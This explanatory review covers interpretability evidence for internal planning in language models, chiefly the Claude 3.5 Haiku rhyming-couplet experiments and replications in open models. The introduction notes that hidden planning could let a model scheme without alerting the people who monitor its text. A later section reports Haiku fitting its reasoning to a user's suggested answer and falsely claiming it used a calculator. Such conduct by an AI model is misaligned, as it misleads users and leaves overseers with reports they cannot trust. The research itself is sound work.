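# Mechanistic evidence of planning, backtracking and search inside reasoning language models

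## What reasoning models do, and how researchers look inside them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) were early examples. The model works through a problem in ordinary prose. It restates the question, tries an approach and draws conclusions from it, and then it may write "Wait", question a step it has just taken and start again another way. To a reader, this looks like planning, self-doubt and search. Researchers can use mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour, to check whether anything like this also happens inside the network.

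Researchers are interested in internal planning and search partly because of safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model able to plan without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people who monitor its text. Internal planning or search would also be relevant to an older worry about mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that run an optimization process towards an objective of their own.

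Reasoning models write measurably different responses from ordinary models. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) gave 100 tasks to five reasoning models and to five ordinary models of the same sizes, and had GPT-4o label every sentence of the responses by type. The reasoning models were "distills" of R1, smaller existing models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Their responses averaged 27.6 sentences, against 14.4 for the ordinary models. Restating the task and deduction made up similar shares of the text in both groups. The reasoning models' responses had larger shares of backtracking, statements of uncertainty and testing examples, and a smaller share of bringing in outside knowledge.

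Counts like these don't show the cause. A model might write "let me try another way" because some internal signal has registered an error, or because such phrases tend to follow similar passages in its training data. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to examine how the network produces a word.

### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, units of text that may be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, needs four of them for "Colosseum", an example from Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, who built a tool for teaching interpretability to non-experts. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately.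 Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the rule for layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a normalization step:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. This makes it easy for experimenters to add their own vector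 at some point, or swap one vector for another, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

Attention lets each position draw on itself and on earlier positions, but not on later ones. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The system converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. To get the next token, the system appends the picked token to the input and runs the network again.

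This loop makes the chain of thought part of the computation. Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers, so the depth of the network limits how many steps can build on one another. Once the model has written "17 × 4 = 68", the "68" enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can work on it. But the loop carries little information, because the model reduces a vector of thousands of numbers at the top of the network to a single token, and only that token returns to the first layer. Later positions can also use activations from earlier positions through attention, but only from a lower layer to a higher one, so the upper layers' results at one position can reach the lower layers at the next only through the written tokens.

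### Two places where a plan could be

Planning or search could happen in the written text, over many forward passes. The model writes a candidate solution, an assessment of it and then another candidate, and each piece of text becomes input for what follows. Planning or search could also happen in the activations, within a single pass. Before the network outputs a token, it may already represent a word that will come several positions later, or more than one possible answer, and the text may not show any of this.

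Evidence about a model's chain of thought does not show what happens in its activations, or vice versa. A chain of thought might list three approaches even though the activations had fixed the answer from the start, and a network might compare alternatives internally but write down only one.

In intermediate cases, the computation extends over many token positions, but a reader still cannot see it in the text. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studies computation across filler tokens, which are meaningless characters used in place of a chain of thought. Intermediate results could be partly decoded from the activations at those positions, at least on tasks that break down cleanly into steps.

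### Planning, backtracking and search

In everyday use, planning means working out which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. That is hard to test in a network, and Hanna and Ameisen replace it with two conditions that an experiment can check. They call the result latent planning. A model engages in it if it has an internal representation of some token or concept $t$ that meets both:

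- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to output $t$ at a later position, beyond the very next token.
- *Backward planning*: the same representation causes the model to produce a context into which $t$ fits.

Hanna and Ameisen use the word "causes" in the first condition to respond to earlier studies, which had treated it as a sign of planning when future tokens could be predicted from activations. Their counterexample is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier could very likely predict from the model's activations after "4" that "10" will come three numbers later. But the model only needs to add two to the last number each time. The classifier would succeed because the output is regular, even though the model has no plan.

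The second condition excludes cases in which a model represents the answer early but doesn't use it to choose the words that come before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may already be active at the word "Texas", and deleting it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two words later. That would satisfy forward planning. But "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the representation probably didn't influence that word. By contrast, the natural ending to "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", the model has to take account of a noun it has not yet written. If a representation of "accountant" raises the probability of "an", the model has planned backward, over a very short distance.

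This definition of planning requires little. It sets no minimum distance beyond the next token, and it doesn't require the model to have considered any word other than $t$. A network could choose "accountant" immediately, shape the sentence to fit it, and meet both conditions without comparing alternatives.

Search means generating several candidates, evaluating them and selecting among them. Every forward pass ends with a score for each token in the vocabulary and a choice between them, so if "evaluating" is read loosely, all next-token prediction would be search. Stronger evidence would show that the network computes where a candidate leads and uses the result to keep or drop it.

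Backtracking means leaving or re-examining the current line of reasoning, in the text or in hidden states. This includes a check that ends by confirming the original step. Venhoff and colleagues use the label more narrowly, only when the model abandons its approach and explores another. Both definitions differ from backtracking in a classical search program, which restores an earlier state and continues from there. A language model that only appends tokens cannot do this, because its failed attempt stays in the input, where the model can still attend to it.

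### Reading activations: probes and the logit lens

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while the network itself stays frozen. They collect activations $h$ from many examples, label each example with the property of interest, and fit

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the learned parameters and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. They then test the probe on examples that it has not seen. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes of this kind on rhyming couplets. A model receives the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and completes the couplet with a line ending in "night". The probe gets the activation at the line break, before the second line exists, and has to predict the word that will end it.

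If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activation contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may encode the property in a way that no linear classifier can detect. A more flexible probe would detect more of these cases, but it could also memorize labels or do part of the computation itself. Incidental patterns in the examples can also inflate accuracy.

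The logit lens needs no training. It applies the network's own unembedding matrix $W_U$, which normally acts only on the last layer, to an intermediate activation:

$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

The result is the ranking of the vocabulary that the network would give if it stopped at layer $\ell$. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues that uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens applied to the word "Tower" at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Applying the lens at every layer shows roughly how a prediction forms.

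The lens relies on middle layers encoding information in the format that the output layer reads, but they often don't. In one example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model. The paper introduced the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer and succeeds on the same text. Training the correction pushes every layer's readout towards the model's final prediction, which Barez and colleagues warn can hide the intermediate steps that a researcher wants to see. Both lenses produce a ranking of words, and *Reading Between the Dots* notes that such a ranking cannot show computation in the attention patterns or in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores.

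A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, is better suited to questions about planning. It estimates how a small change to an activation would alter the final layer at the same position and all later ones, averaged over many prompts. Its readout therefore reflects what the activation tends to promote later in the text, as well as in the next token. The readout still consists of single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write can be hard to recognise.

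### Changing activations: patching and steering

Probes and lenses leave the network's computation as it is. Activation patching interferes with it. Lincroft and colleagues explain the procedure with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the first prompt and stores its activations, runs the second to confirm its normal output, and then runs the second again with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the first. If the model now answers "Paris", that one activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. Venhoff and colleagues write the effect as

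$$\Delta L = L(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})) - L(x),$$

where $L$ is some measure of the output, such as the score of the answer token, and "do" marks the forced replacement. Repeating the patch at every layer and position yields a map of where the decisive information sits and where it moves.

When Lincroft and colleagues patched the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first for that activation, so its top-ranked word was a poor predictor of how the patch would change the answer.

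Patching locates information but does not explain how the network computes it. A whole activation carries many things at once, and the patch swaps them all. A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere that makes up for the change. To see more detail, researchers build attribution graphs, which map how interpretable features (directions or units that represent something specific, such as a particular word) influence one another and the output on one prompt.

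A steering vector changes behaviour by adding a fixed direction to the residual stream. The commonest recipe is the difference of means. Let $D_+$ be a set of prompts or passages that show some behaviour and $D_-$ a set that do not, and let $a(p)$ be the activation for item $p$ at a chosen layer. The vector is

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p_i \in D_+} a(p_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p_j \in D_-} a(p_j).$$

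Topics and phrasings common to both sets largely cancel out, leaving the direction $u$ in which the two sets differ. During generation, the experimenter replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha u$, where a positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it. Refusal is the standard example. Researchers average the activations on requests that a model refuses and subtract the average on matched requests that it answers. They can then make the model refuse more often by adding the result, or less often by subtracting it.

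Successful steering is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but it does not establish that the network normally uses that direction to produce it. Barez and colleagues caution that the vector may act on several features together, that it may work through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use, and that a direction found on one kind of task may fail on another.

A vector that makes a reasoning model write "Wait" more often might strengthen an internal error signal, or it might just promote the word. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied the logit lens to a vector associated with the detection of mistakes and found "Nope", "Wait" and several Chinese words for "but" near the top of the ranking. That ranking alone fits both explanations. The study also found that adding the vector more strongly made models detect more errors in tests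 of reasoning, which is harder to explain if the vector only promotes certain words.

### Decodable but unused

A network can hold information without using it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and did about as well on networks trained with mixed tenses.

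Much of that information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63 percent, still above chance. In separate artificial tasks, networks encoded properties that the researchers had added to the data as pure noise. Training does not penalise a network for encoding such information, provided it does not interfere with the task.

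The same gap appears in more recent models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when the model answered incorrectly, a linear probe on its last layer still identified the correct answer 74 percent of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba. A linear method often recovered a concept's category, but the directions it found had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted.

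*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a sharper test, using a probe for true and false statements in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The study broke the probe's direction into features and separated those that the model's output also depended on from those that mattered only to the probe. Deleting the shared features flipped up to 27 percent of the model's outputs, while deleting the same number of probe-only features flipped 6 percent and deleting random ones flipped 1 percent. Ranking the features by their importance to the probe was a poor guide to which ones drove the model's output, since the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent.

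Hanna and Ameisen ran the corresponding test on a supposed case of planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A small probe could predict which of four common animals would appear from the activations at the end of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1) was 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced the activations at that position, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the activations held a plan, the model should have introduced that other animal. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and in most cases it still introduced the original one.

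One likely reason is that the opening sentence remains in the input, so the model can work out the same animal again from the rest of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that a plan spread over several positions could survive their patch, but they doubt there was one because the sentences did little to set up the animal they named. For example, "small, curious" could describe a fox or many other animals.

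Ma and Rui have a term for each side of the distinction. They call an activation a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme from it much better than from activations elsewhere. They call it a "causally active planning site" only if replacing it redirects the model to a different rhyme. In their tests on couplets, the largest models of all three families had a planning-compatible representation at the line break, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, had a causally active planning site. In the others, attention had apparently brought information about the rhyme to the line break, where a probe could find it, while the model still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

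## A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from one rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They prompted it with "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

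The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. A model could improvise, writing a plausible line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could pick the last word first and write a line that leads to it. The researchers expected improvisation and set out to show that the model didn't plan, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers.

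### Building an attribution graph

They looked for the mechanism with an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, explains how to build one. A single neuron in an MLP layer often responds to many unrelated things, so neurons would make poor units for the graph. Instead, the researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using a much larger number of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, and an average token activates about 235 of them.

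A feature at layer $\ell$ reads the residual stream $x_\ell$ there, and it can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one:

$$a_\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_\ell x_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{k\to\ell}\, a_k$$

Here $a_\ell$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell$, JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ approximates the true MLP output $y_\ell$. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}_\ell$ and $y_\ell$, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Researchers then label a feature by reading passages in which it is highly active and checking which tokens it promotes.

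Replacing Haiku's MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that only approximates Haiku, because the transcoder has a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. To study one prompt, the researchers add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP output at each layer and position, as an "error node". They also freeze the normalization scaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original run. With these corrections, the replacement model produces exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt.

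Both corrections limit what the graph can explain. Nobody can interpret an error node, so any part of the computation that passes through one remains unexplained. Because attention is frozen, the graph can show which information moved between positions, but not why attention moved it.

With these parts frozen, the direct effects of features on one another simply add up. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

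$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct paths between them. A source with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the target's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and the researchers group them by hand. Several features that all relate to rabbits, for example, become a single box in the final diagram.

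The result is a hypothesis about Haiku, because the corrected copy could reach the same output by a different route. In tests on a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the copy and the original responded similarly to a disturbance one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. They therefore check each graph by changing features in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of these changes, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

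### From a rhyme sound to a word

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph backwards from the output "rabbit" and found an important part of the circuit at the newline token after "grab it,", before the model had written any of the second line. If the model had improvised, features for the rhyme and features for the meaning should have come together at the end of that line.

Features active on "it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et", which activated features for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the position just before the final word, these word features strengthened other features that promote the output "rabbit". The full graph also contained features for sounds earlier in the possible final words, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

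Six words separate the newline from "rabbit", and attention has to carry the information across them. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show why the last position draws on the newline rather than some other token.

### Changing the planned word

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives the new ending as "a powerful habit". In another test, the researchers injected a feature for "green" found in a separate poem. The model then wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

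The "green" result is informative because the first line was still in the input, so Haiku could have ignored the injected word and worked out a rhyme for "grab it" when it reached the end of the second line. The models in Hanna and Ameisen's animal-story test seem to have done something similar, working out the original animal again.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested the intervention at one token at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", adding "green", and measuring the probability of the final word. Only the intervention at the newline had an effect. If the "green" feature merely made the word "green" more likely, adding it near the end of the line should have worked too. The result suggests that the model later retrieves the word from the newline.

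To suppress a feature in these interventions, Ameisen and colleagues set it to a negative multiple of its original value, because they report that setting it to zero often isn't enough to change the output. When they inject a feature, they often use a much higher activation than it normally has. They suspect that such strong interventions are necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism. The experiments could therefore overstate how much the model relies on these features in ordinary use.

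A later experiment with a different tool supports the original finding in Haiku. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They could then edit a plan as text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", and convert the edited text back into an activation. When they replaced the activation at Haiku's newline with the edited one, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan, the model consistently produced "mouse". They scaled the new activation to the size of the old one, so the result didn't depend on an unusually large activation.

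The same substitution failed in Claude Opus 4.6, a newer Anthropic model, although the description of its newline activation also pointed to "rabbit". Steering worked better, succeeding about half the time. The researchers took the difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and unedited descriptions, and added it at the newline. Some of the resulting lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan might matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that their reconstruction might be too imprecise. Planning may therefore be more complex in newer models than in Haiku, where it happens at a single site.

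### Forward and backward planning

The changes to the final word are evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. It contained the same "rabbit" features at the newline. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a", and the comparison features promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit".

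They then let the model rewrite the whole line, with 500 samples for each experiment, and found that the line's structure changed to suit the new ending. They repeated the injection on a random sample of 25 poems, using "rabbit" and "green", and the line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and Haiku's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." With "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." Another rabbit injection produced a line about "a timid hare", which suggests that the injected features represented the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

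The features appear to specify how the line should end, and the model writes the rest of the line to fit. If the injection had only changed the topic, a line about green things would still be likely to contain both a meadow and the word "green", but this wouldn't explain why the injected word so often came last.

The couplet meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because changing the representation at the newline changes the final word and the words leading up to it.

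The 70 percent figure measures how often an injected word can control the ending. It doesn't measure how often Haiku plans without interference, because the injection could also work when the model had no plan of its own.

### Whether two candidates amount to search

Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as "considering multiple alternatives", because the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together. This description partly fits search, since the network produced more than one candidate, used one, and could still use the other when the researchers suppressed the first.

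The evidence for evaluation is much weaker. Lindsey and colleagues don't identify a step in which the network works out a line for each word or compares the resulting lines. A simpler account is that the rhyme features activate both words, "rabbit" receives extra support from the carrot in the first line, and the more active candidate has more influence on the text. This would be much like the ordinary competition between possible next tokens, except that it would happen six words earlier.

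The couplet is better evidence for planning than for search. The evidence for search would be stronger if researchers found a feature that tracked, for example, how well a line ending in "habit" could follow from the first line, and showed that changing this feature changed the choice of word.

In their discussion, Lindsey and colleagues write that models use representations of goals to select "goal-maximizing behavior". In the poem, the goal is a single word that the model has represented for one line, and the experiments don't show it comparing possible lines by how well they achieve that goal. Lindsey and colleagues also leave open how a model would represent a more complex plan, since a fixed set of features would probably not be enough.

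### Working back from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a second case of working backwards, this time in a chain of thought. The problem required Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. In one version of the prompt, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku then gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5.

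The graph traces the 0.8 to features for the suggested "4", for "5" and for "divide by 5", which together activated a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. When the researchers inhibited the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" features, the model's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Haiku consistently wrote steps that led to the new one.

The researchers compared this with a problem Haiku could solve, the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model actually computing the square root of 64. It reached the correct answer whatever answer the user suggested, although its responses sometimes expressed doubt along the way. In a third case, Haiku had to find the cosine without a suggested answer, and it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but it was incomplete and can't rule one out.

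In the cosine case, as in the poem, a later result determines an earlier part of the text. But the cosine case is weaker evidence that models form plans of their own, because the user supplied the 4, while Haiku came up with "rabbit" itself. Nainani and colleagues exclude cases from their planning tests if the later token already appears in the prompt, because the model might just be attending to it. Haiku did do more than copy the suggested answer, since it divided it by 5 to get a value that the user hadn't given.

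This example is more directly relevant to reasoning models than the poem is, because the written steps appeared to derive the answer but were actually determined by it. The graph doesn't show why Haiku used the user's suggested answer. Lindsey and colleagues speculate that features related to sycophancy might be involved, but their method doesn't trace what causes attention to focus on that answer.

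### Limits of the evidence

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words in the other half, or Haiku may not have planned those lines. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, improvised the ending of the same couplet rather than planning it.

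The choice of examples also limits the conclusions. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases where it succeeded. They present these as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. The cases don't show how common planning is, and a failed graph doesn't mean the model wasn't planning.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is also not a reasoning model. It can write out steps, as in the cosine problem, but writing the couplet did not require it to notice a mistake or try another approach. The same method would be difficult to apply to a reasoning model. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words took a few hours of human work, while the chains of thought of reasoning models could run to thousands of words.

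## Searching for the same planning in open models

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers can't repeat the "rabbit" experiment on it. Three teams have looked for the same kind of planning in open models, which anyone can download and modify: Hanna and Ameisen; Ma and Rui; and Maar, Paperno and colleagues, in *What's the Plan?* (2026). Their models ranged from 0.6 billion (0.6B) to 70 billion (70B) parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. All three teams found that a model can represent a coming rhyme or answer before writing it, and that changing this representation changes the output. They reached different conclusions about whether the model also uses the representation to choose the words leading up to the rhyme or answer, and about how much model size matters.

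### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied five models from the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6B to 14B, and began with planning over a very short distance. The models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with the correct article, "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen used 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an".

The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it, and the 4B and 8B models fell in between. The smaller models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a parallel task that began "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they got the right number but wrote "there are 1 dog".

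Attribution graphs for the 14B model showed features for "accountant" already active at the word "is". These activated other features that promote "an". To check that the model relied on the "accountant" features, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero where a model had succeeded and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Zeroing them made "an" less likely. Boosting them made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because "a" is the default and the model needs the noun only to depart from that default. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features didn't help.

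The researchers had to rule out a simpler explanation, that the vector for "accountant" might happen to point partly in the direction that the output layer maps to "an". The feature would then raise the score of "an" directly, and no later step would have to work out which article fits the noun. To isolate this direct effect, they repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen at their original values. The effects became much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through later features, such as the ones that promote "an".

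A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case choosing the article would involve no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is much less plausible as a unit.

The 4B and 8B models appear to have the mechanism but use it unreliably, since far fewer planning features were active when they got "an" wrong than when they got it right. The mechanism also doesn't extend to every similar task. When the models had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", none wrote "la" in more than 60 percent of the cases that needed it. Few planning features were active in this task, and changing them had little effect.

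### Couplets in Qwen-3

For a longer test, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics and asked each model for a second line. The prompt turned off the chain of thought that Qwen-3 models can write before answering. The 14B model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, or about 80 percent if a shared vowel counts as a rhyme.

The larger models' circuits worked differently from Haiku's. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed," the 14B model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began this line. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line of verse became active. They made the model attend back to the end of the first line and bring the sound "-ayed" forward, and the model then chose a word that matched it.

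The rhyme features at the end of the first line were the most likely place for a plan. The researchers multiplied them by −3 and added the rhyme features of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 14B model then showed forward planning by producing the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, fairly close to its normal success rate. The words before the rhyme also changed, and in the 8B and 14B models they changed more than under ordinary random sampling.

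But the different words may not lead up to the new rhyme. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to that rhyme, it should have reached the rhyme more often from the steered line than from the original. It did so about equally often from both. They conclude that the models show no strong backward planning in couplets, although the two largest showed slight signs of it.

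A few circuits contained features for a particular word, such as a "night" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers steered with these features in plain story text, the model sometimes wrote a phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10 percent of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the wording to fit it.

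### Where the models keep the rhyme

Haiku's plan was at the newline between the two lines. Ma and Rui checked whether 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families use the same position. If the newline holds a plan, a probe should predict the final word more accurately from the newline than from the first word of the second line, even though the newline is further from the rhyme.

In Gemma-3, the newline's advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. The Qwen3 and Llama-3 models up to 8B showed no clear advantage, but the largest model in each family did. This lookahead did not extend to ordinary text, where a probe predicting the word eight tokens later did no better than guessing from word frequency.

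For the patching tests, Ma and Rui wrote pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They patched every layer at one position, and the table gives the share of second lines that then rhymed with the other first line in the pair.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
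| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B, the only model that used the newline, one layer at a time. The effect of patching the newline peaked at 63 percent in layer 33 of 62. Patching the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to work. By then the model had apparently copied the rhyme to the newline. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word stayed effective through all the layers.

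The 63 percent figure is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 48 to 78 percent, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent. The difference from the other models is much larger than this uncertainty.

The copying depends on a few attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each have their own pattern of which positions to read from. Ma and Rui identified five heads, in layers 28 and 30, that attend strongly from the newline to the last word. They changed only the last word, recorded these heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted them into a normal run. The model produced the new rhyme 57 percent of the time, which is about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole activation. In a simpler version of the test, patching the top three heads had almost no effect. Patching randomly chosen heads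 had no effect.

### The same site in a smaller model

Ma and Rui describe the use of the newline as "a distinct emergent phenomenon tied to specific model scale and architecture". The part about scale is hard to reconcile with the results of Maar and colleagues, who tested 23 models from 1B to 32B. They computed difference-of-means steering vectors for pairs of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added them at a single token. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B.

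The measurements don't conflict, because Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2. Both teams found the effect in Gemma-3-27B, and Ma and Rui got the same pattern in their three largest models when they replaced patching with steering. The Gemma2 9B result does change the interpretation, because size can't be the deciding factor if a 9B model uses the newline while Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B don't. Something in the design or training of particular Gemma models might explain the difference, but neither team has identified it.

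In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads. After the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", the model normally wrote that the house stood for years "enduring every trick". When steered towards the rhyme "-ain", it preferred "sun and rain". Copying only the two heads' outputs from the steered run recovered 59 to 93 percent of the shift in scores across four couplets.

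These heads read from the last word as well as the newline. In Gemma3 27B, the researchers also blocked later tokens from attending to one or both of these positions. The model still rhymed well when they blocked one, and failed only when they blocked both. It may therefore normally take the rhyme from the newline and keep the last word as a second source. That would help explain why patching the newline fell well short of 100 percent.

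These open models also seem to store something less specific than Haiku did. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between two rhyming words, "night" and "light". They could shift the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered between rhyme families. The first line already fixes the rhyme sound, so a model that carries the sound forward is only storing a constraint, whereas Haiku had already narrowed the options to words such as "rabbit" and "habit".

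### Whether the second line prepares for the rhyme

Maar and colleagues report backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen3 models of the sizes in which Hanna and Ameisen found little. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the model to supply the missing word. Without the first line, the model had no sign that it was completing a rhyme, but it still chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme family, the model chose a word from that family about as often as it chose one from the original family for normal lines.

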